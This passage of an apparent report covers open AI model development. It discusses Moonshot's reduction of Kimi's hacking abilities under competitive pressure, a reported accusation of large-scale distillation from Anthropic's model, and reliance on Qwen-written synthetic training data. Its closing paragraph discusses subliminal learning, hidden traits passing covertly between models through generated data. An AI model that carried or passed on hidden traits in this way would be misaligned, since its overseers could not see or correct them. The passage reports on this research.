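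Competition also discourages deeper cuts. Moonshot advertised that Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. If the model's hacking ability comes from its general coding skill, Moonshot could not remove much more of that ability without losing customers to rivals. Deeper cuts would also make the model less useful to people who defend software, whom Moonshot says open models help. Rules that apply to every company would reduce this pressure. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, which would at least hold Chinese companies to the same rule.

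Developers also depend on text from models they didn't train. Companies routinely use a strong model's answers to train a cheaper one, a practice called distillation. Forkast reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly doing this on a large scale with Anthropic's Fable model. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains the difference. If so, another company's choices partly determined what Kimi K3 could and couldn't do.

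Open developers disclose more about how they rely on each other. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes what it calls a "sovereign" model, trained partly on synthetic examples that Nvidia generated with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on those examples must also follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses. The German-English model, which its developers also call "sovereign", used several versions of Nvidia's web data, including one in which a Qwen model did all the rewriting.

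The evidence on subliminal learning suggests that hidden traits are less likely to pass from Qwen to a model with a different base. Visible habits, such as what a rewritten page emphasizes or leaves out, can still carry over. The German-English team can read samples of the rewritten pages, but Alibaba has not published the training data for the Qwen model that wrote them.
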